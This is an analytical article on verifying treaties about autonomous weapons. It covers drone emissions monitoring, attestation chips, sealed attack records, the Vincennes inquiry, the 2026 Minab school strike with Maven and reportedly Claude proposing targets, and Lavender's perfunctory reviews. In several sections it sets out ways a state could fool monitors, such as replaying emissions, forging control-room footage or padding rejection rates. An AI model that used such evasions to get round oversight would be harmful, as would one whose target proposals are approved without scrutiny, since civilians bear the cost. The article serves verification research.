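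Continuous monitoring makes false alarms more of a problem. If a sensor checks a drone 100 times during a flight, and each check independently has a 1% false-alarm rate, an unaltered drone has a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Inspectors would have to set a much stricter threshold for an alarm, and would then miss smaller changes.

### Ageing parts and battlefield interference

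*REMOTE* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019), by some of the same researchers as *IDEA*, tested how well emissions monitoring works despite ordinary variation. They recorded the emissions of one board and used the recording to monitor 30 boards of the same design. After they adjusted for small differences in clock frequency, the system made no errors. Without the adjustment, it raised false alarms almost constantly on 13 of the boards. In a 24-hour test, the clock frequency shifted by less than one part in a million, apparently because the room's heating changed, and even this small shift made older methods much less accurate.

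The result for the 30 boards is encouraging, because inspectors could hardly make a separate recording for every drone in a fleet. But a day is too short to test for ageing. Mittelsteadt notes that wear changes a chip's emissions, and Thummala and colleagues report that the electrical behaviour of genuine old parts can overlap with that of counterfeits. Ageing matters less for one-way attack drones, which mostly sit in storage and fly once. For reusable drones, inspectors could make a new recording every year or so, but any illicit software already on the drone would become part of the approved pattern. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues warn that users must confirm that a device is uncompromised before updating its reference recording.

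Interference is a bigger problem in the field than in the laboratory. The researchers tested their system with an active display about 15 centimetres behind the board, but a drone carries motors and a video transmitter, and may fly through heavy jamming. Filters can remove signals at frequencies away from the processor's clock, but they would help less if the jamming overlapped with it. One of the tested boards ran at about 1 GHz, close to frequencies that drone jammers often use. An owner could also create interference deliberately and blame the enemy.

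Inspectors could avoid the interference by measuring drones at their base, but the owner could load the approved software just for the inspection. A sensor that stayed on board would record which software ran during the attack. But on a one-way drone, the explosion would destroy the sensor and any data it had not already transmitted.

More fundamentally, these studies assume that the device's owner wants to catch an intruder, whereas under a treaty the owner is the suspect. The owner keeps the drone for months between inspections and could shield the processor, play recorded emissions to the sensor, or use a second computer outside the sensor's range to choose targets. Seals and surprise inspections would make this harder, but the 99% figure does not measure how often such tricks would work.

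### When a change is lawful

The militarily significant violation is a whole fleet switching to AI control, and in principle this is much easier to detect than one altered drone. If an owner altered all 1,000 drones before an offensive, about 990 would set off alarms instead of the usual ten. Altering 100 would produce about 108 alarms, still far above normal. However, a lawful update to the fleet would look the same.

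Thummala and colleagues note that firmware updates are common during maintenance and that legitimate reprogramming can hide unauthorised changes. Armies at war have strong reasons to update drone software often, because the enemy keeps changing its jamming and camouflage. If each of the 1,000 drones received a lawful update every two weeks, a detector that caught every change and raised no false alarms would report 26,000 lawful changes a year, along with any illicit ones. Retraining a recognition network changes both the hash and the emissions, whether the new training pictures show the latest enemy tank or enemy soldiers.

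A violation may also involve no new software. Suppose the approved software has an autonomous mode that the owner may use only to defend a base against missiles. If the owner switches it on to attack a village, the program stays the same, and the sensor's baseline may already include the mode's emissions. A hash that covers the settings could reveal the change if inspectors arrive before the owner reverses it. Emissions monitoring is weak at detecting such changes because a new setting may barely affect how the program runs. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues could detect a changed dose in a syringe pump only if they knew the correct dose and the change altered the pump's running time enough. Under a human-control duty, neither method could distinguish a lawful flight over a desert from an illicit one over a town.

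Lawful updates would cause fewer problems if the weapon's checkpoint had its own small processor. The owner could then retrain the recognition network every week without changing the checkpoint's hash or emissions. A small processor running one short program also resembles the devices in the 2019 studies much more than a Jetson Orin does. Emissions monitoring therefore seems better suited to the checkpoint than to the drone's AI. But this checkpoint, like others, would not help with one-way attack drones such as the V2U.

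### Signed updates

Digital signatures could help inspectors recognise lawful updates. Before releasing a new version, the owner would show inspectors the parts in the verification zone. If they found no breach, the treaty body would sign the version's hash with a secret key, and the drone's startup program would load only software with a valid signature. Inspectors would also record the new version's emissions on a reference drone. In the example, they would review 26 versions a year instead of 26,000 separate changes.

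A state at war is unlikely to let an international body delay an urgent update. It might accept a narrower rule, under which the treaty body signs only changes to the checkpoint and its settings. For everything else, the owner would sign the update and give the treaty body its hash, so inspectors could later check which version a drone carried. An illicit update would still be possible but harder to deny, provided the owner eventually let inspectors examine the version behind the hash.

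### Who has to trust the chip

Inspectors would still need to know that the drone was running the signed version. Hardware-based attestation can provide evidence of this. When the drone starts, a small program that nobody can alter hashes the next piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the piece after it, and a security chip records each hash. An inspector then sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and the recorded hashes with a secret key that should never leave it, and the inspector compares the hashes with the approved list. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old response.

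Ordinary computers often have a security chip of this kind, called a trusted platform module. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) still describes integrating it smoothly with drone software as a goal. This attestation covers only what the drone loaded at startup, so an owner could leave a deliberate flaw in the approved software and exploit it after take-off. Emissions monitoring might catch this, since Sehatbakhsh and colleagues detected attacks that ran a program's own code in the wrong order without altering the stored program.

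The inspectors would have to trust that the chip's manufacturer had not built in a back door or kept copies of the secret keys, and that the owner could not extract a key. Anyone who had a key could sign false reports. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss similar problems for AI chips in data centres and warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. They describe one remedy, an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Drones would be harder to protect than data centres, where inspectors could install cameras, and an owner with thousands of drones could ruin many chips while learning how to open one. Giving each chip a different key would limit the damage from a single theft, but not from a manufacturer that secretly cooperated with the owner.

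The owner would also have reasons for distrust, since a foreign security chip might leak information about the drone or contain a hidden way to disable it. Inspectors would be just as suspicious of a chip made in the owner's country. The jointly designed security processor that Aarne and Petrie suggest might satisfy both sides, if each could confirm that the drones contained it. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could probably design and test one version of such a processor in less than two years and then add it to existing AI chips. But even a trustworthy chip can provide evidence only about the computer it is connected to. Inspectors would still have to open drones to check that this computer controls the weapon and that no other computer can.

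## Sealed records of each attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed checking each attack afterwards instead of inspecting the drone, because an owner can change a drone once inspectors leave. The attacking state would record a person ordering the attack, keep the recording, and give the treaty body only a hash of it. Gubrud and Altmann wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want autonomous weapons banned. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with some additions.

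The scheme suits a total ban best, because under that rule every lawful attack by a non-exempt uncrewed weapon begins with a person's order. Under an anti-personnel ban, a drone may lawfully attack trucks without any order, so the useful evidence would be the video of what it attacked. Under a human-control duty, the recording would have to include the earlier order that set the limits on area and time.

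### What the console and the weapon record

The operator's console would keep the fuller record, including the video and other data on the operator's screen, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, and every command the console received. It would also record codes identifying the operator and the commander who are accountable for the attack. Gubrud and Altmann suggest storing these codes in physical keys that the two people would have to look after at all times. The weapon would not work without the keys.

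In Altmann's version, this record runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to attack. He calls the device that stores it a black box, the popular name for an aircraft's flight recorder. A second black box, on the weapon, logs events such as a missile launch, with their times. The state keeps the contents of both.

Each black box has a companion "glass box", a device whose hardware and software anyone can examine. The glass box at the console stores a hash of the record and the time of the attack order, a pair that Gubrud and Altmann call a use-of-force identifier. Immediately after the attack, the console sends the identifier over the radio link to the weapon's glass box, which stores it with the time the weapon fired and a hash of the weapon's own data.

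Inspectors from the treaty body would visit periodically to download the identifiers and check that the glass boxes were properly installed and working. Altmann says a state could also copy the identifiers to a national server for the treaty body to download more often. The treaty body would later pick an attack and ask for the originals. Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the recording no longer helps an enemy.

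Storage would cost very little. Two video streams of 2 megabits per second each produce 30 megabytes in a minute, so recording the last minute of a million attacks would take 30 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Altmann notes that armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, and he considers the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. His cost argument is more convincing for a large drone that carries missiles than for an attack drone that costs a few hundred dollars and would need its own glass box.

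### One attack, second by second

Take an invented attack in which an operator fires a drone's only missile at a truck.

| Time | Event | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:50.0 | Operator marks the truck on the screen | Console |
| 14:03:10.0 | Operator orders the attack | Console and its glass box |
| 14:03:10.6 | Missile leaves the drone | Drone and its glass box |
| 14:03:12.0 | Console's identifier reaches the drone | Drone's glass box |

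Ten months later, the treaty body asks for the originals. It runs the hash function on the console's record and gets the same code that inspectors collected, so nobody has altered the video or the command log since they collected it. It does the same for the drone's record. The identifier in the drone's glass box shows that this drone had a working link to this console within two seconds of the attack. The order came 0.6 seconds before the launch, early enough to have caused it.

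The command may not have caused the firing. Gubrud and Altmann treat the order of the two times as a necessary condition for it to have done so, but software on the drone could have fired at 14:03:10.6 anyway. Software that ignored commands would be unlikely to fire just after one every time, so a long run of matching times would be much better evidence than a single pair.

The inference also depends on the clocks' accuracy. If the recorded gap between the order and the launch is 0.6 seconds and each clock is accurate to within 0.1 seconds, the true gap is between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds, and the order came first. If each clock may be wrong by up to 0.5 seconds, the true gap could be anywhere from minus 0.4 to 1.6 seconds, so the missile may have left before anybody ordered the attack. The time stamps can establish which event came first only if the recorded gap is larger than the two clocks'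 greatest possible errors added together.

A bad clock can also make a lawful attack look illicit. If the drone's clock is one second slow, it stamps the launch at 14:03:09.6, apparently 0.4 seconds before the order. A cheap quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day. Many drones correct their clocks using satellite navigation signals, but armies jam these signals and sometimes fake them. The console and the drone could compare clocks over their own link just before take-off. The drift over a one-hour flight would then stay below a tenth of a second.

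Accurate clocks would matter less if the console sent a hash before the launch. The identifier reaches the weapon after the attack, so it cannot show whether the order or the launch came first. The console could instead hash its recording up to and including the order and send that hash with the order, and the drone's glass box could store it before the missile left. Because nobody can compute the hash of a recording that does not exist yet, the stored hash would show that the recorded order preceded the launch even if both clocks were wrong, as long as the glass box kept its own entries in the right sequence.

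### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash does not prove that a record is true, or even that it dates from the day of the attack. If inspectors collect identifiers every three months, a state that can tamper with a glass box has up to three months to stage footage of an officer at a console, combine it with the drone's real video and enter the hash under the time of the attack. Sending the identifiers to the treaty body on the same day would reduce that time to hours.

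But frequent reports would reveal more about the war, because their time stamps would show how many attacks a state had ordered and when. A sudden rise might give away an offensive. Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who broke into the treaty body's database would find only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. A state could avoid revealing the pattern of its attacks by sending one combined hash every day, even if it had made no attacks.

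The glass boxes are harder to trust, because they stay with the state under suspicion. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) says that authenticating monitoring equipment is still "an open problem in arms control". Under New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, inspectors mainly checked that their neutron detectors reacted to a test source, and did little or nothing to look for tampering in the detectors' software. With an open design, inspectors know what a glass box should contain, but they still have to confirm that the box in front of them matches it. The state could also alter or replace the box after they leave. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes adding security processors to AI chips, considers it very difficult to prevent anyone from swapping such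 a chip out of a weapon in a conflict.

A forger would have to match facts that other people can check. If a bystander's film shows the truck turning left at 14:03:05, the drone's video should show the same turn. Kallenborn notes that states may also intercept orders or discussions about using autonomous weapons, which they could compare with the record. These checks are weakest for the scene in the control room, which is the part most likely to be forged and which no outsider saw. The drone's video of the truck would be genuine whether a person or software gave the orders. AI-generated video has made it much easier than it was in 2013 to fake footage of hands on a joystick. An operator might also leave both identity keys in the console all day while software gave the orders. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command was a particular person's action, and claim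 only that the evidence could be hard to forge.

Even a genuine record shows only that a person gave an order, not that the person judged the target. In the example, the operator had 20 seconds between marking the truck and firing at it, enough time to look for civilians nearby. If the gap had been one second, the record would still contain an order. Gubrud and Altmann wanted standards to prevent this. The commander would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and the operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. The record could show whether both actions happened and how far apart they were, but not how carefully a person had considered a target that software proposed.

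### The USS Vincennes recordings

A US inquiry in 1988 gives some support to the idea that records can correct the accounts of the people who made an attack. On 3 July that year, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar data and its operators' actions on tape, and the navy had the tapes delivered by hand to a laboratory in Virginia.

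The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the tapes to reconstruct every button the main console operators pressed and what their consoles displayed. The reconstruction contradicted the crew's accounts on several important points.

| | What crew members reported | What the inquiry found from the recorded data |
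|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Falling by 1,000 feet per mile | Rising continuously, to 13,500 feet |
| Route | Turned off its route to attack | Stayed in its assigned air corridor |
| Transponder | A military code used by Iranian F-14s | The code assigned by the airport's control tower |

One of the crew's operators probably did receive the military code once, perhaps from a military aircraft on the ground at the same airport, because he had left his equipment pointed there while the airliner flew on.

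The inquiry, whose findings the defence secretary approved within seven weeks of the attack, also corrected the Pentagon's first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. The inquiry put the speed at between 400 and 475. The navy is unlikely to have doctored the tapes, since they contradicted the Pentagon's account, but outsiders had only its word for that. If the navy had given a neutral body a hash of the tapes on the day of the attack, it could have proved that nobody had altered them since.

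The attack would have passed the time-stamp test. The captain turned the firing key at about 06:54:05 and the missiles left at about 06:54:22, so clock errors of a few seconds would not have changed the result. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would have correctly classed the attack as human-controlled, although the captain based his decision on false information.

The tapes did not show why the information was false. The petty officer who kept reporting that the aircraft was descending had a display that would have shown it climbing. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, blamed stress and fatigue, and cited "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a threat reject data that do not fit. He thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that that report would have settled the captain's decision either way.

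The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* later offered a different explanation. The captain had asked about the aircraft by its track number, which the computer had by then reassigned to a US Navy jet. The crew replied that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet. If this is right, comparing the crew's reports with the airliner's radar track would have revealed the error but not its cause. The record of an attack therefore needs to include the labels and numbers the software showed the operator, as well as the raw video or radar data. Gubrud and Altmann's console record should do this, since it includes whatever was on the screen.

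### Attacks that leave no record

A state that planned an illicit attack might not record it. The treaty body would then have to learn of the attack from another source and notice that no identifier matched it. In a large war, this would be difficult with time stamps alone, because there would often be other attacks in the same minute. Gubrud suggested in 2014 that the codes might also tie a record to a place. A precise place would reveal more if the database leaked, so a state might prefer to give only the nearest 50-kilometre square.

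It is easier to stop a state from deleting a record later. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a system for tracking warheads in which each new entry includes a code from the previous one. If attack records worked the same way, a state could not remove record 411 without changing the codes in record 412 and every later record. This would not reveal an attack that the state never recorded.

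States will sometimes lose records innocently, for instance when a shell hits a control station. The treaty body could check for deliberate losses by comparing the records it requested at random with those it requested on suspicion. If a state had lost 5% of the former but 75% of the latter, accidents would be unlikely to explain the difference.

Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body. An unregistered drone could attack without a glass box. Altmann would look for such weapons by exchanging information on weapon types, inspecting bases, observing manoeuvres, collecting witness accounts and searching the internet. Registration would also make wreckage more useful as evidence, because a drone with no registered glass box would breach the treaty even if nobody could tell who had chosen its target. But armies at war assemble drones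 in workshops near the front, and in their haste they would probably leave some unregistered.

One-way attack drones are a more serious gap, because the explosion would destroy the glass box too. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This removes the independent second record, so a cheater would only need to tamper with the station, and matching hashes would be weaker evidence that the data is unaltered.

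It also requires a working link in the last few seconds, when jamming or flying low behind trees or buildings often cuts the connection. Suppose the drone's final data are missing from 90% of AI-controlled attacks and, because of lost links, from 30% of human-controlled ones. Missing data would then be three times as likely under AI control, so finding them missing would raise the probability of AI control from 10% to only 25%. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these weapons still have to be devised.

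Automatic defences need a different test, because nobody orders each shot. Gubrud and Altmann accept the usual exemption for supervised defences against missiles and shells, but add that if a person still has time to decide, the system must wait until the danger forces an automatic response. They would still want records kept of these systems. A useful record would show who switched on the automatic mode and when, and the radar track of whatever the system fired at. The track would help show what the target was, since an object approaching a ship at 300 metres a second is probably a missile and one approaching at 15 is probably a boat with people in it. In 2024, Altmann still listed these defences among the questions to investigate, together with a systematic study of cheating.

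### Which records to open, and when

In the 2013 paper, the treaty body would request a record only when it had enough evidence to suspect a breach. A year later, Gubrud added the option of a quota of random checks, and Altmann's latest version allows both. Requests prompted by suspicion, for example after a reaction that seemed too fast for a person, should find more violations per record opened, but random requests have the diplomatic advantage of not being accusations.

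If a state reports 1,000 attacks in a year, and the original records for 20 of them would not support its claim of human control, opening 50 records at random gives about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 20. Opening 150 gives about a 96% chance. But every opened record shows foreign experts how the state's forces find and attack targets, so the quota of records to open would probably be the hardest number to negotiate.

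Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details. A single hash of the whole record would not allow this, because an extract would have a different hash from the full record. The glass box would have to hash the record in pieces, such as each second of each video, and then hash the list of results. The state could then release the film of the operator's hands and withhold the drone's video, and the treaty body could confirm that the film was part of the original record. But the treaty body would not see the target, so the check would be of little use under an anti-personnel ban.

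The warhead proposal uses a more powerful tool, the zkSNARK, which is a mathematical proof that hidden data satisfy a stated rule. A state could use one to prove that the time stamp on the order was earlier than the one on the launch, without revealing either time stamp. But nobody could write a similar rule to check whether the operator had thought about the target.

Waiting up to a year protects military secrets, but it prevents the scheme from meeting Nitze's standard of detecting a significant violation in time to respond. If a fleet switched to AI control at the start of an offensive, the treaty body might not confirm it until after the war was over. Gubrud thinks the prospect of exposure should be enough to deter violations. That is plausible for a state that relies on allies who value the treaty, but much less plausible for one that expects to win quickly or fears destruction.

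Such a state could also refuse to open its records or stop making them. Aarne and Petrie see a similar weakness in security processors that can verify a commitment but not enforce it, since a state could end the verification and break its commitment at any time. They think the arrangement could still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind. The same conditions seem to apply to sealed records, and they would favour agreements between rivals of similar strength.

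### Progress since 2024

Altmann sees the main problem as political will rather than technology. He proposed that engineers first test glass boxes in simulations, and that states join later for trials with real hardware. One of his models is the UK–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised verifying the dismantling of a nuclear warhead. Nobody seems to have published a prototype for attack records since his proposal. The warhead system is probably the closest design, and its combination of American and Russian hash functions would be worth copying, because it means neither country has to trust the other's standard.

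No state at the UN talks appears to have proposed letting other states check sealed records of its attacks. The closest idea was traceability. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft no longer included a passage asking states to make the effects of these weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) also asked for these concepts to be restored, if not in their old place then in the part about testing and training. But the deleted passage asked for traceability only for the people responsible for using the weapon, not for other states.

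Another possible starting point is the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, which asked states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters, such as its search area, without human intervention. Comparing sealed copies of the parameters from before and after a flight would be a simple way to check this, although the draft did not require such copies.

No treaty body exists to hold the hashes either. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the Review Conference in November. Altmann thinks states could begin without a treaty by giving their hashes to a trusted intermediary, which would confirm on request that a recording was authentic. A state accused of an autonomous attack could then publish its record of that attack. States would presumably publish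 only the records that cleared them, but the intermediary would already hold the hashes of the others, so critics could ask to see those records.

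## The Minab school strike and AI-proposed targets

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Tomahawks normally fly to a location chosen before launch, so if a person chose the school's location, this was not an autonomous attack. But US forces were using the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by Palantir, to help select targets. Sealed records could show that somebody ordered the attack, but not whether that person assessed the target or merely approved what the software proposed.

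A total ban or an anti-personnel ban would probably not cover such a strike, because a person who approves it in even one second has still ordered it. A duty to maintain human control might cover it. An inspector enforcing that duty would have to look for perfunctory approval, in which a person formally decides but adds almost nothing to the software's choice.

### What outsiders could establish

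The most thorough public account comes from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which published its report in September 2026. Its investigators interviewed 73 witnesses for the whole report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters, and studied satellite images, videos and munitions. They had no access to Iran, and the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, says in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that the findings capture only part of the violations. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

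There is strong physical evidence that the weapons were aimed at the school. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighboring naval base, and found that two munitions had hit the school a short time apart. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the school building "was the intended point of impact". Human Rights Watch (2026) had already inferred from the pattern of direct hits that the weapons were accurate and guided. It also found that a wall separated the school from the base and that the school had its own street entrance.

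The missiles therefore hit what they were aimed at, but this does not mean that the planners knew the building was a school. The mission thought the planners had been reckless and described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A finding of recklessness depends on what the planners knew and disregarded, which the mission had to infer mostly from external evidence. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

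Casualty counts differ. The mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Minab's prosecutor counted 156. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

American officials have confirmed very little. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, testified in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. As of 23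 October, the Pentagon had not published the findings or announced when it would.

### What unnamed officials described

Most of what is publicly known about the choice of target comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which cited people involved in the unpublished inquiry. They described an old error that nobody corrected. The school stood on land that had been part of the naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that dates the wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, according to the summary of Bloomberg's account in *Pentagon Blames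 AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The main database continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then recommended the site for attack on the first day. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven's help, staff put together target lists in minutes, work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Some staff trusted its recommendations too much, and some reportedly expected it to flag outdated intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. The command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike.

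Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because people seem to have left a wrong entry in the database, software seems to have passed it on, and other people then approved it. Erfan's headline is too strong, because the Pentagon has published no finding and Bloomberg's sources blamed old intelligence and staff cuts as well as reliance on AI.

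Reports also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was used with Maven. The Decoder said, citing earlier reports, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Anthropic's logs, if it kept any, might help settle this.

*UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters article carried by Ynet, states that the UN report found the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Other accounts of the Minab strike don't mention a commander. If this is right, a recent tip may have put the school on the target list, and both the old database entry and Maven may have mattered less than Bloomberg's sources suggest. An inspector would want to resolve this discrepancy early.

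David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, told a conference in India on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. He was giving his own assessment, not reporting the inquiry's findings. He is probably right, since Pentagon officials say that human commanders always decide whether to strike. But he would also be right if that person had approved the strike without looking at the evidence.

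### How data become a proposed target

Maven combines information from drones, radar, satellites and text, and displays it in a single program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the most important targets in Iran and helped to choose the weapons. The full procedure is secret, but a decision-support system like this has to do roughly the following.

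| Step | What the software does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Combines images, signals and written reports | Decide which sources to use and how recent they must be |
| Find | Recognises an object in an image, or retrieves a site from a database | Compare the image or entry with newer information |
| Rank | Puts the candidates in order of priority | Ask why a site ranks high, or remove it |
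| Plan | Suggests a weapon and a point to aim at | Check who is nearby, and at what time of day |
| Approve | Displays the proposal | Order the attack, reject it or ask for more evidence |

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Minab strike went wrong at the second step. Officers at the later steps could have done their work carefully and still hit the school, because their screens would have shown the building as a military site. The analyst in 2019 may therefore have had a better chance of preventing the strike than the officer who approved it in 2026. Semafor's military experts likewise said that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

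Human Rights Watch argued in March that the military's preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war rather than "a blameless mistake", because armed forces must take all feasible precautions. This is a reasonable reading of the law, and it applies whether or not software proposed the target. However, an inspector checking human control has the narrower task of establishing whether a commander exercised real judgement, and a violation does not settle this because a commander can break the law with or without exercising it.

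Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a later Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information and reviews planned targets more carefully before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the main databases by itself.

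These changes would probably have helped in Minab. They would also help an inspector, since each warning and each decision to override one could leave a record. But reviewers may treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound. According to Bloomberg, some already did so when Maven had no warning function.

### Five records that would help an inspector

If a treaty body could ask a state for the internal records of one strike and statistics for the whole campaign, all stored so that later changes would be detectable, five kinds of record would help it tell whether human approval was a real judgement or a formality.

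| Record | Suspicious value | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what first proposed the target | Software proposed it, and no person added evidence | The software found a real target that people had missed |
| What the reviewer saw | A label and a score, with no recent image | The reviewer had studied the site elsewhere |
| Time per decision | A few seconds for an unfamiliar site | Another team had already spent days on it |
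| Rejection rate | Almost zero over thousands of proposals | Earlier reviewers had removed the bad ones |
| Independent checks | None, or only checks that use the same database | No other source covered the site |

The first record is hard to define. Minab probably entered the database because a person identified a naval base there many years ago, correctly at the time. Maven may then have moved the site from a long list of facilities to a short list of targets for the first day. Either step could count as the first proposal, so the inspector would need the whole chain, including who created the entry, who last confirmed it and what put it on the strike list.

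A record of the reviewer's screen should include the date of every image, because a sharp picture from 2012 could look more convincing than a blurred one from last week. It should also list what the reviewer could have opened but did not. If a newer image was one click away in 300 cases and nobody looked at it in any of them, the approvals were probably perfunctory. If the system held no newer image, whoever supplied the data may be at fault.

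A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have spent longer on each target because they work in parallel, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. If 20 reviewers each worked for 12 hours, they would have had an average of 14.4 minutes for each target. The actual number of reviewers isn't public.

The spread of review times may be more informative than the average. A careful reviewer should need longer for a building in a town than for a radar station in a desert. If the reviewer spends 15 seconds on each, the difficulty of the case apparently doesn't affect the decision. But a state that expects inspectors to check the times can tell its officers to leave each file open for ten minutes, and the log would look much the same whether or not they studied the files.

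A rejection rate means little unless the inspector knows how many proposals were wrong. Suppose software proposes 2,000 targets and reviewers reject two. If 10% of the proposals are wrong, the reviewers missed at least 198 of the 200 errors. If only 0.2% are wrong, there were four errors, and the reviewers may have caught half of them. An inspector would therefore need an independent estimate of the error rate, perhaps from specialists who re-examine a random sample in detail.

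A state can also inflate the rejection rate by having the software add 100 obviously bad proposals, such as a lake, for reviewers to reject. For a better test, a military could add 50 plausible false targets to a training exercise and record how many the reviewers caught. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to see whether the staff notice. Doing this in a real campaign would be more realistic but dangerous, because any false targets the reviewers approved would have to be withdrawn before anybody attacked them.

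Independent checks are probably the most useful of the five records, since they leave evidence outside the targeting system. But they must also be independent of the original information. If three officers had all consulted the same database entry for Minab, that would count as only one check. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times. A recorded search of public sources would have been good evidence that somebody had tried to verify the target, and the search would probably have prevented the strike. For a remote bunker, the same search might find nothing, so the lack of a recorded search would be less suspicious.

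Several suspicious records would be stronger evidence of illicit AI control than one, unless something else could explain them all. In a real emergency, for instance, a sudden order to attack 1,000 targets might shorten reviews, lower the number of rejections and leave no time for outside checks.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known figure for review time comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender used surveillance data to rate most of Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

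The officers said a reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. One said he had added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". According to Abraham's sources, the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a random sample of several hundred cases by hand and finding that it was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender marked about 3,700 of them wrongly.

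The content of the reviewers' check seems more damning than its 20-second length. Confirming that the target was male would catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake but not a man who wasn't a militant, and spending longer on the same check wouldn't change that.

Lack of staff does not fully explain the short reviews either, because the army had some choice about how long to spend on each name. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, a team of 20 would need about 39 such days. That might still be too slow for an army in the first weeks of a war, and ten minutes might be too little to judge whether somebody is a militant.

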